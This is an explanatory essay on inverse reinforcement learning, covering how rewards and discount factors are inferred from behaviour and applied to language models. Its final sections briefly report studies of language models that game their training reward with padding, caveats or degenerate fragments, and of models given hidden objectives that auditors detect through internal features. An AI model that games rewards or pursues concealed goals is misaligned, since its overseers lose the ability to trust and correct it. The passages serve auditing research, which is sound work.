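With the first set of rewards, the agent buys a membership because it wants to be fit, and then gives in to temptation. With the second, it likes buying memberships and has little to gain from exercise. Someone who wanted to help the agent act on its long-term interests would encourage it to exercise only in the first case.

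Skalse and Abate show that this problem is widespread. Suppose an agent gives the next step a weight of 0.5, as the hyperbolic curve does, and an analyst wants to know what the agent would do with a constant γ of 0.9. In any episodic environment where actions can affect which state comes next, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same observed behaviour but has different optimal policies at 0.9. Choosing a γ of 0.5 doesn't always avoid this, because it matches the curve for one step but not for longer delays, and in some environments the difference matters.

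These results allow any reward function. An analyst who knows that people don't enjoy paying membership fees can rule out the second set of rewards, and a few such facts may be enough in practice. Skalse and Abate also leave open which kind of planning best describes people, and how harmful it is to assume the wrong discount curve.

### When the assumed model is wrong

The harm from a wrong assumption is better understood when γ is constant. Even a small error in γ can lead to an inferred reward with the wrong optimal policies. Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of their work, that it can be hard to establish afterwards which value an agent used.

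The misleading rewards don't have to be extreme. Suppose an agent at the gym has a γ of 0.6 and the original rewards of −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits. Exercising is then worth −16 + 0.6 × 30 = 2. An analyst who assumes a γ of 0.5 could recover a reward of 17 for exercising and −30 for what follows, because 17 − 0.5 × 30 is also 2. This reward describes an agent that enjoys exercise and suffers for it afterwards. If the analyst then used the recovered reward with the agent's true γ, exercising would be worth 17 − 0.6 × 30 = −1, and the analyst would advise the agent to go home.

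Errors in the transition probabilities can do just as much harm, as Skalse and Abate proved in the 2022 paper that contains their first result on γ. Overlooking an agent's false beliefs is one such error.

Random errors are less of a problem. The same paper shows that an analyst who assumes soft-optimal choice will recover a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. For example, the agent might take the best action 80% of the time and choose evenly among the others, which isn't how a soft-optimal agent behaves. The analyst can still work out the best action from the recovered reward, though perhaps not how much better it is than the others. This guarantee doesn't hold if the analyst assumes a strict optimiser.

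Temptation isn't a random error of this kind. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. Smoking is this person's most frequent action, but not the one they value most on reflection. An analyst who assumes soft-optimal choice may predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker wants.

Skalse and Abate also found in 2024 that even if the behavioural model is right, a small error in measuring the policy can produce a large error in the reward. Suppose one agent chooses tea over coffee 51% of the time and another does so 49% of the time. Their policies are almost the same, but they prefer different drinks, so their rewards are as far apart as possible on the researchers' scale. However, the scale doesn't measure how strong a preference is. Giving either agent the wrong drink would hardly matter to it, so a large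 distance doesn't always mean a serious mistake.

### One behaviour, many planners

It might seem that the analyst should infer the behavioural model from the data too, instead of assuming it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't support this. They use the word "planner" for the process that turns a reward into a policy. If p is the planner, R the reward and π the observed policy, the analyst is looking for a pair such that p(R) = π. There are always many. At the gym, all of these pairs produce an agent that buys a membership and then goes home:

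| How the agent plans | What its rewards are |
|---|---|
| It is naive and discounts hyperbolically | −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits |
| It takes the action with the highest immediate reward | +1 for buying and for going home afterwards, 0 for everything else |
| It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for buying and for going home afterwards, 0 for everything else |
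| It follows a fixed rule and ignores rewards | 0 for everything |

An agent that always takes the lowest reward does as badly as it can by its own standards, but with a suitable reward function it can imitate any other agent. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Giving the opposite planner the reward −R produces the same policy as giving p the reward R, because the two minus signs cancel. A person who seems to pursue happiness fairly well could therefore want misery and be very bad at getting it.

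The ambiguity between γ and the reward is a mild version of this problem, in which the analyst knows everything about the planner except one number. An experiment that changes the delay before a reward can often determine that number. But no experiment on behaviour can distinguish a planner and its reward from the opposite planner with the negated reward, because both pairs produce the same behaviour in every situation.

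Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce something, written K. Any pair that fits the behaviour is itself a way of producing the policy, since a computer can run the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy:

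$$K(p,R)\;\ge\;K(\pi)-c$$

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. The last three pairs in the table nearly reach this limit. Each consists of the policy itself and a few extra lines of program, such as "take the action with the highest immediate reward". Their complexity is at most K(π) plus another constant, so a preference for simplicity gives no strong reason to reject them.

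Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the pair most people would consider right is probably more complex, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes, and the policy alone doesn't include this information. Someone looking for the simplest pair would therefore tend to reject the right one. Even if the right pair were simple, its opposite would be almost as simple, because adding minus signs adds very little code.

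### Using more than behaviour

Nobody seriously thinks people are trying to be miserable, so an analyst can exclude such planners from the start and consider only those that psychology makes plausible. Evans and colleagues did this when they allowed for false beliefs, randomness and two kinds of hyperbolic discounting. Behaviour can be informative within a limited set like this. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't count against the practice, but it means that part of the conclusion comes from the assumptions and not from the data.

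Some of those assumptions are about values. If we say that the smoker wants to quit and gives in to temptation, we side with the smoker's long-term wishes over the momentary ones. Choosing a planner therefore raises the same question as the dispute about whether impatience is a preference or an error, and psychology may not be able to answer it.

An analyst can also ask the smoker. If the smoker says they regret each cigarette, temptation is a more likely explanation than a simple liking for smoking. Skalse and Abate suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with other data, and cite a 2018 study that trained agents to play Atari video games from both demonstrations and people's stated preferences. But speech is also behaviour, and an agent that did the opposite of what it wanted might also say the opposite. The analyst therefore has to assume that people usually know what they want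 and say so. This is far more plausible than assuming every action is optimal, but people can be mistaken about themselves or give the answer they think others want to hear.

Changing the delay can test the discount curve itself. If the agent in the waiting example discounts hyperbolically and the prize, R, is d steps away, its log-odds of waiting are R/(1 + d) − 2. With data for delays of one, two and three steps, the formula that recovers a constant γ gives

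$$\frac{R/3-R/4}{R/2-R/3}=\frac{1}{2}$$

An analyst with only these three delays would report a γ of 0.5. Repeating the calculation for delays of two, three and four steps gives 0.6. If γ were constant, both answers would be the same, so a fourth delay can show that it isn't. But a changing risk of losing the prize could produce the same pattern.

### Biases that reveal preferences

Biases can also make a reward easier to infer. Suppose an agent can take a small prize now or a prize of 8 one step later, and the observer doesn't know whether the small prize is worth 2 or 5. A strict optimiser with a γ of 0.9 values the later prize at 7.2 and waits in either case, so the observer can't tell from its choice what the small prize is worth. An agent with a γ of 0.5 values the later prize at 4. It waits if the small prize is worth 2 and takes it if it is worth 5, so an observer who knows its γ can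 infer the small prize's value from its choice.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this idea more widely. They altered different parts of the Bellman equation to simulate biases such as optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. In 20 small random environments, they then used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 possible rewards an agent had. When they knew the agent's bias exactly and had enough data, every bias except the one based on loss aversion could make the inference more accurate than for a perfectly rational agent.

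Each bias helped inference only at some strengths, and very strong biases often made it worse. The result shows that biases can help, but it doesn't establish that people's actual biases do.

The researchers also simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way whatever its reward, so an observer learned almost nothing about the reward. When it planned three steps ahead, a strong enough preference for speed made it overtake by driving off the road. On average, observing this short-sighted driver gave about as much information as narrowing four equally likely rewards to two.

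The advantage disappears if the observer misunderstands the bias. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased agent as soft-optimal could be worse than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the original guess about the reward. In one grid, a short-sighted agent goes to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for it to consider. An observer who assumes soft-optimal choice concludes that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one.

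An approximate account of the bias was often enough to avoid this. If the observer knew the kind of bias but not its strength, the inference was usually better than with the soft-optimal model. It was also better when the observer mistook a limited planning depth for a low γ, or the reverse. This is reassuring for studies that may have confused the two, but it applies to how well an observer recovers the reward, not to whether the reported depth or γ is right.

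All of these agents were simulated, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the inferred one against it. Chan and colleagues point out that asking people for their rewards would require assumptions about how biases affect what they say. Learning the biases from data is also difficult. Shah and colleagues (2019) had tried this and found only a very limited improvement over the soft-optimal model, which they attributed to their neural network being unreliable.

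### Agents that are still learning

Even an unbiased agent may act against its preferences if it hasn't yet discovered them. Someone choosing films might try dramas and several other genres before finding that she likes thrillers best. An analyst who treats her early choices as settled preferences will overestimate how much she likes dramas.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about the preferences of an agent that is still learning. The learner sees its rewards, but the observer sees only the learner's actions. The paper considers two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner may make mistakes, but its average loss compared with always acting as well as possible shrinks towards zero. A soft-optimal learner chooses according to its current estimates of how good each action is, and these estimates gradually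 become accurate.

An observer of a no-regret learner can find the best action simply by assuming that the learner's most recent action was the best one. In a problem with one state, this rule gives the observer a total loss of at most 1 + f(T), where f(T) is the upper bound on the learner's own total loss after T steps. If there are several states, the observer applies the rule to each state separately, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

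However, the observer can't find out how much better the best action is. Suppose the film viewer watches ten dramas and ten thrillers, and then only thrillers. After 100 films, 90% have been thrillers, and an analyst who assumes soft-optimal choice with σ at 1 will estimate that a thriller is worth 2.2 more to her than a drama. After 1,000 films, the share is 99% and the estimate is 4.6. Her tastes haven't changed, and she might have settled on thrillers even if she liked them only slightly more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that the average error in the estimated rewards will shrink for every no-regret learner.

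A soft-optimal learner reveals more because it never stops choosing worse actions. If the viewer still watches a drama now and then, the long-run frequency shows how close the two genres are in value for her. The researchers prove that in a one-state problem, an observer who knows σ and the sum of the rewards can recover the rewards by matching the learner's average choice frequencies. The learner's early experiments matter less as the record grows. With several states, a similar method recovers the values of actions, but the observer must still separate immediate rewards from later ones.

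The paper sets γ to 1 throughout, so it can't address that problem. But patience affects how people learn. Trying an unfamiliar genre may waste an evening, and the benefit of discovering a new favourite comes later, so a patient viewer has more reason to experiment. An analyst who saw her keep trying new genres would have to decide whether she was patient, enjoyed variety or was still unsure what she liked.

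## Can the method explain what AI systems do?

Engineers record the reward and discount factor they use to train an artificial agent, so researchers can compare a recovered reward with the original, which isn't possible with a person. Giwa and Lee made this comparison with simulated agents, but those agents behaved exactly as the method assumes. Trained neural networks are a harder test because training may not produce the behaviour the theory predicts.

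The recorded γ is also not always the one that best describes the trained agent. In the waiting example with a prize of 3, a strict optimiser waits at any γ above 2/3, so training with a γ of 0.7 or 0.99 should lead to the same policy. Training may also stop early. Suppose an agent starts out waiting half the time and would eventually wait 67% of the time if trained with a γ of 0.9. If training stops when it waits 60% of the time, an analyst who knows the rewards (and takes σ to be 1) will estimate a γ of 0.80, which correctly describes the agent's behaviour even though the engineers used 0.9.

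### What γ means when a model writes text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, describe this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, so a step is one token, not a fixed length of time.

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. It usually gets a single score, R, at the end of the response. If the response has T tokens, the discounted reward at the first token is

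$$\gamma^{T-1}R$$

When γ is 1, the length of a response doesn't affect the value of its score. When γ is 0.999, a score of 1 is worth 0.91 at the start of a 100-token response and 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-token response, so discounting favours shorter responses.

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, and researchers rarely try other values. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports that standard training from human feedback has not used discounting, but suggests that models trained to reason at length may need it. One such model produced up to 13 solutions before giving its final answer.

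A γ of 1 doesn't make a model far-sighted in the everyday sense, because there are no rewards after the response ends. The model is rewarded for considering what happens to the user next week only if the score reflects it.

When γ is 1, only the total score counts, so it also makes no difference how the score is divided among the tokens. Researchers can therefore treat the whole response as a single action, as *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) do. But this removes γ from the problem, so their methods can't estimate it.

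In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained with a γ below 1 gave shorter responses than models trained without discounting and were, on average, as accurate. For this comparison, the researchers chose the γ that gave the shortest responses without reducing accuracy in training. They also found that too low a γ can make a model less accurate.

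A developer can also get short responses by keeping γ at 1 and subtracting a penalty for every token. A penalty of 0.0006 per token favours a correct 100-token response over a correct 1,000-token one by the same amount as a γ of 0.999. An analyst who saw only correct responses of these two lengths couldn't tell which method the developer had used.

Problems that the model can't solve would help to distinguish discounting from a per-token penalty. If a wrong answer scores 0, discounting gives the model no reason to keep it short, but a per-token penalty does. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that such a penalty may lead a model to stop early instead of solving the problem.

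There may not be a single training γ to recover. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained a model with several rewards, each with its own γ. A low γ worked best for a penalty on repetition, because it linked the penalty to the tokens that caused it, while a high γ worked best for the reward for correct answers. When the γ for correct answers was lowered, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. An analyst might read this as impatience, and here the training record would support that reading.

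None of the studies described below estimates a language model's discount factor from its behaviour. Models trained with a γ below 1 would be good subjects for a first attempt, because the analyst could check the estimate against the value used in training.

### Predicting what a model writes

A recovered reward can support three claims about a language model. The weakest is that the recovered reward predicts what the model writes. A stronger claim is that the recovered reward matches the reward used in training, and the strongest is that the recovered reward is the model's own reason for writing what it does.

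Joselowitz and colleagues trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. A toxicity classifier provided the training reward. They then recovered a reward using a margin rule that pushes the scores of non-toxic texts above those of toxic ones. They report that the recovered reward agreed with human labels on 84% of comments for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Their breakdown of errors on 500 test comments implies lower figures of about 75% and 85%.

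These figures are weaker evidence about the trained models than they seem. The researchers fitted the reward to 1,500 comments from a public dataset, half of them toxic, apparently as stand-ins for what a model would write before and after ideal training. The result therefore partly measures how easily a computer can learn to recognise toxic comments. The recovered rewards performed much worse, with an accuracy of about 50% for the smaller model, when the researchers used models whose training had barely changed their outputs, which left the method little to learn from.

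Bou and colleagues tested prediction more directly by checking whether the recovered reward scored a model's response after training higher than its response to the same prompt before training. For models trained to avoid toxicity, it did so in 75% of pairs of responses at 1 billion parameters and 77% at 8 billion. For models trained to be helpful, the figure was about 73% at both sizes. Guessing would give 50%, so the rewards predict something about what training changed.

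Their method is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one, which helps identify texts for which the reward is unreliable. The researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, and uncertainty about the reward was higher for an altered example than for an unaltered one in 86–88% of comparisons. A toxicity score barely distinguished altered examples from unaltered ones. The researchers acknowledge that their rewards are simple weighted sums of text features, which may be too restrictive for complex behaviour.

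### Matching the training reward

A recovered reward can predict well without being close to the training reward. Patel and colleagues compared several methods on 20,000 pairs of responses from the 410-million-parameter model, before and after training against toxicity. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. They also measured each recovered reward's distance from the true one, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2 (the exact opposite).

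| Maximum entropy method | F1 score | Distance from training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Extra weight on texts it misclassifies, using true labels | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Extra weight on pairs it finds difficult, without labels | 0.80 | 0.82 |

In Patel and colleagues' results, the best predictor was the furthest from the training reward, which contradicts their statement that this kind of method came closest. They also prove that concentrating on difficult pairs narrows the set of possible rewards, and conclude that the distance from the true reward can't increase. But a narrower set is an improvement only if it still contains rewards close to the true one. They add that their data covered only toxicity and may not capture the model's broader preferences.

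For Joselowitz and colleagues' larger model, the recovered reward matched the training classifier on 72% of test comments. That isn't much better than one of their failed rewards, which matched it on 64% by classifying every comment as non-toxic.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, provide the best evidence of a match. Their method relies on how training usually works. The developer penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the strength of this penalty acts like the temperature σ. If training succeeds fully, the probability of each response is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Solving for the reward gives

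$$R(x,y)=\sigma\log\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}+\sigma\log Z(x)$$

where x is the prompt, y is the whole response, π₀ is the model before training and π_E is the model afterwards. Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. The analyst doesn't know it, so the formula can compare two responses to the same prompt but not responses to different prompts. Like the sceptic's logarithmic reward, it also fits any change in behaviour, whatever caused it.

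Beigi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with five different reward models and then tried to recover each one. They trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's response from among several by the original model, and used its scores as the recovered reward. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89 across the five cases, although they claim in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case. Both rewards ranked the same response higher in 84–88% of pairs.

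They then used each recovered reward to train a fresh copy of the original model. Another language model compared each copy's responses with those of the model they had studied and chose the copy's 46–49% of the time, so the two were nearly equal in quality. Imitation did worse, at 39%. A method that learns from the same pairs without producing a separate reward did slightly better, at 50%.

These results are good evidence that an inverse method can approximately recover a training reward when its assumptions hold. The researchers trained the models with the same kind of penalty that the method assumes, so the tests don't show how well it would work after a different kind of training. They also say they don't need to recover the exact training reward, only one that faithfully explains how the model's behaviour changed.

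Bou and colleagues found that an inaccurate reward can have obvious effects. They trained a model to avoid toxic text, using a reward recovered from the first fifth of their data. The model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but don't continue the text sensibly. Rewards recovered from more of the data led to coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

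### Weighing honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, started from a theory of how people speak politely. They asked models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's cake that they privately rated from one to five stars. The models chose from eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The theory assumes soft-optimal choice between possible remarks u, given the speaker's true opinion s:

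$$P(u|s)\propto\exp\{(w_1U_{\text{inform}}+w_2U_{\text{kind}}+w_3U_{\text{appear}})/\sigma\}$$

The three terms measure how well a remark conveys the true opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it projects the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to appear to have. The researchers estimated the weights w and this balance, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty.

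The toxicity studies learn a reward from many features of text, and an analyst has to work out afterwards what that reward means. Murthy and colleagues define the possible goals in advance and estimate only how important each one is, so the result is easier to interpret. But if a model has some other goal, the method can only represent it in terms of the predefined goals. Each answer is a single choice with no later reward, so there is no discount factor.

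They applied the method to commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Models that reasoned briefly before answering projected 0.23 more honesty on the scale than those that didn't. The fitted weights predicted held-out answers with about half the squared error of randomly chosen weights, a weak baseline.

For open models, the researchers could compare the weights with the training data. Training on a dataset designed to promote truthfulness and instruction-following led to a higher weight on conveying the true opinion than training on one that emphasised harmlessness. This fits the purpose of the data, but the researchers couldn't check the weights themselves because no recorded reward was divided into these three goals. The choice of original model seemed to matter more than the choice of dataset. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that goals chosen to describe people may not be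 the best for describing language models.

### The model's own reason

Even a perfect match with the training reward wouldn't show that the reward is the model's reason for what it writes. The reward shaped the model during training, but the model doesn't receive it when answering a question. Training against toxicity might produce a model that predicts what would offend the reader or one that just avoids certain words, and both could get the same reward.

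Training a fresh copy with the recovered reward shows that the reward can produce similar behaviour, but not that the model under study contains anything like it. Beigi and colleagues also divided their recovered rewards into features, such as padding and unnecessary caveats, and used these features to detect responses that earned a high score without being good. They needed examples of such responses, so the method may miss unexpected kinds. The features come from the network the researchers trained to compute the reward, not from the language model itself.

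An experiment in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what is needed, although it doesn't use inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting a brand of mousse cake. They searched the models' internal activity for features that were more active when a model pursued its objective. Suppressing these features while the models wrote reduced the share of responses that showed the hidden objective from 100% to 0%. Suppressing them only while the models read the prompt had no effect.

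The features therefore helped to cause the behaviour, which no recovered reward in the other studies has been shown to do. But this doesn't show that they represent a goal. A feature that represents the brand's name might pass the same test, because a model that can't produce the name can't promote the cake. In a stronger test, a researcher would recover a reward from a model's outputs and look for an internal feature that tracks it. They would then change that feature and check whether the model's choices between new options shift as the reward predicts.
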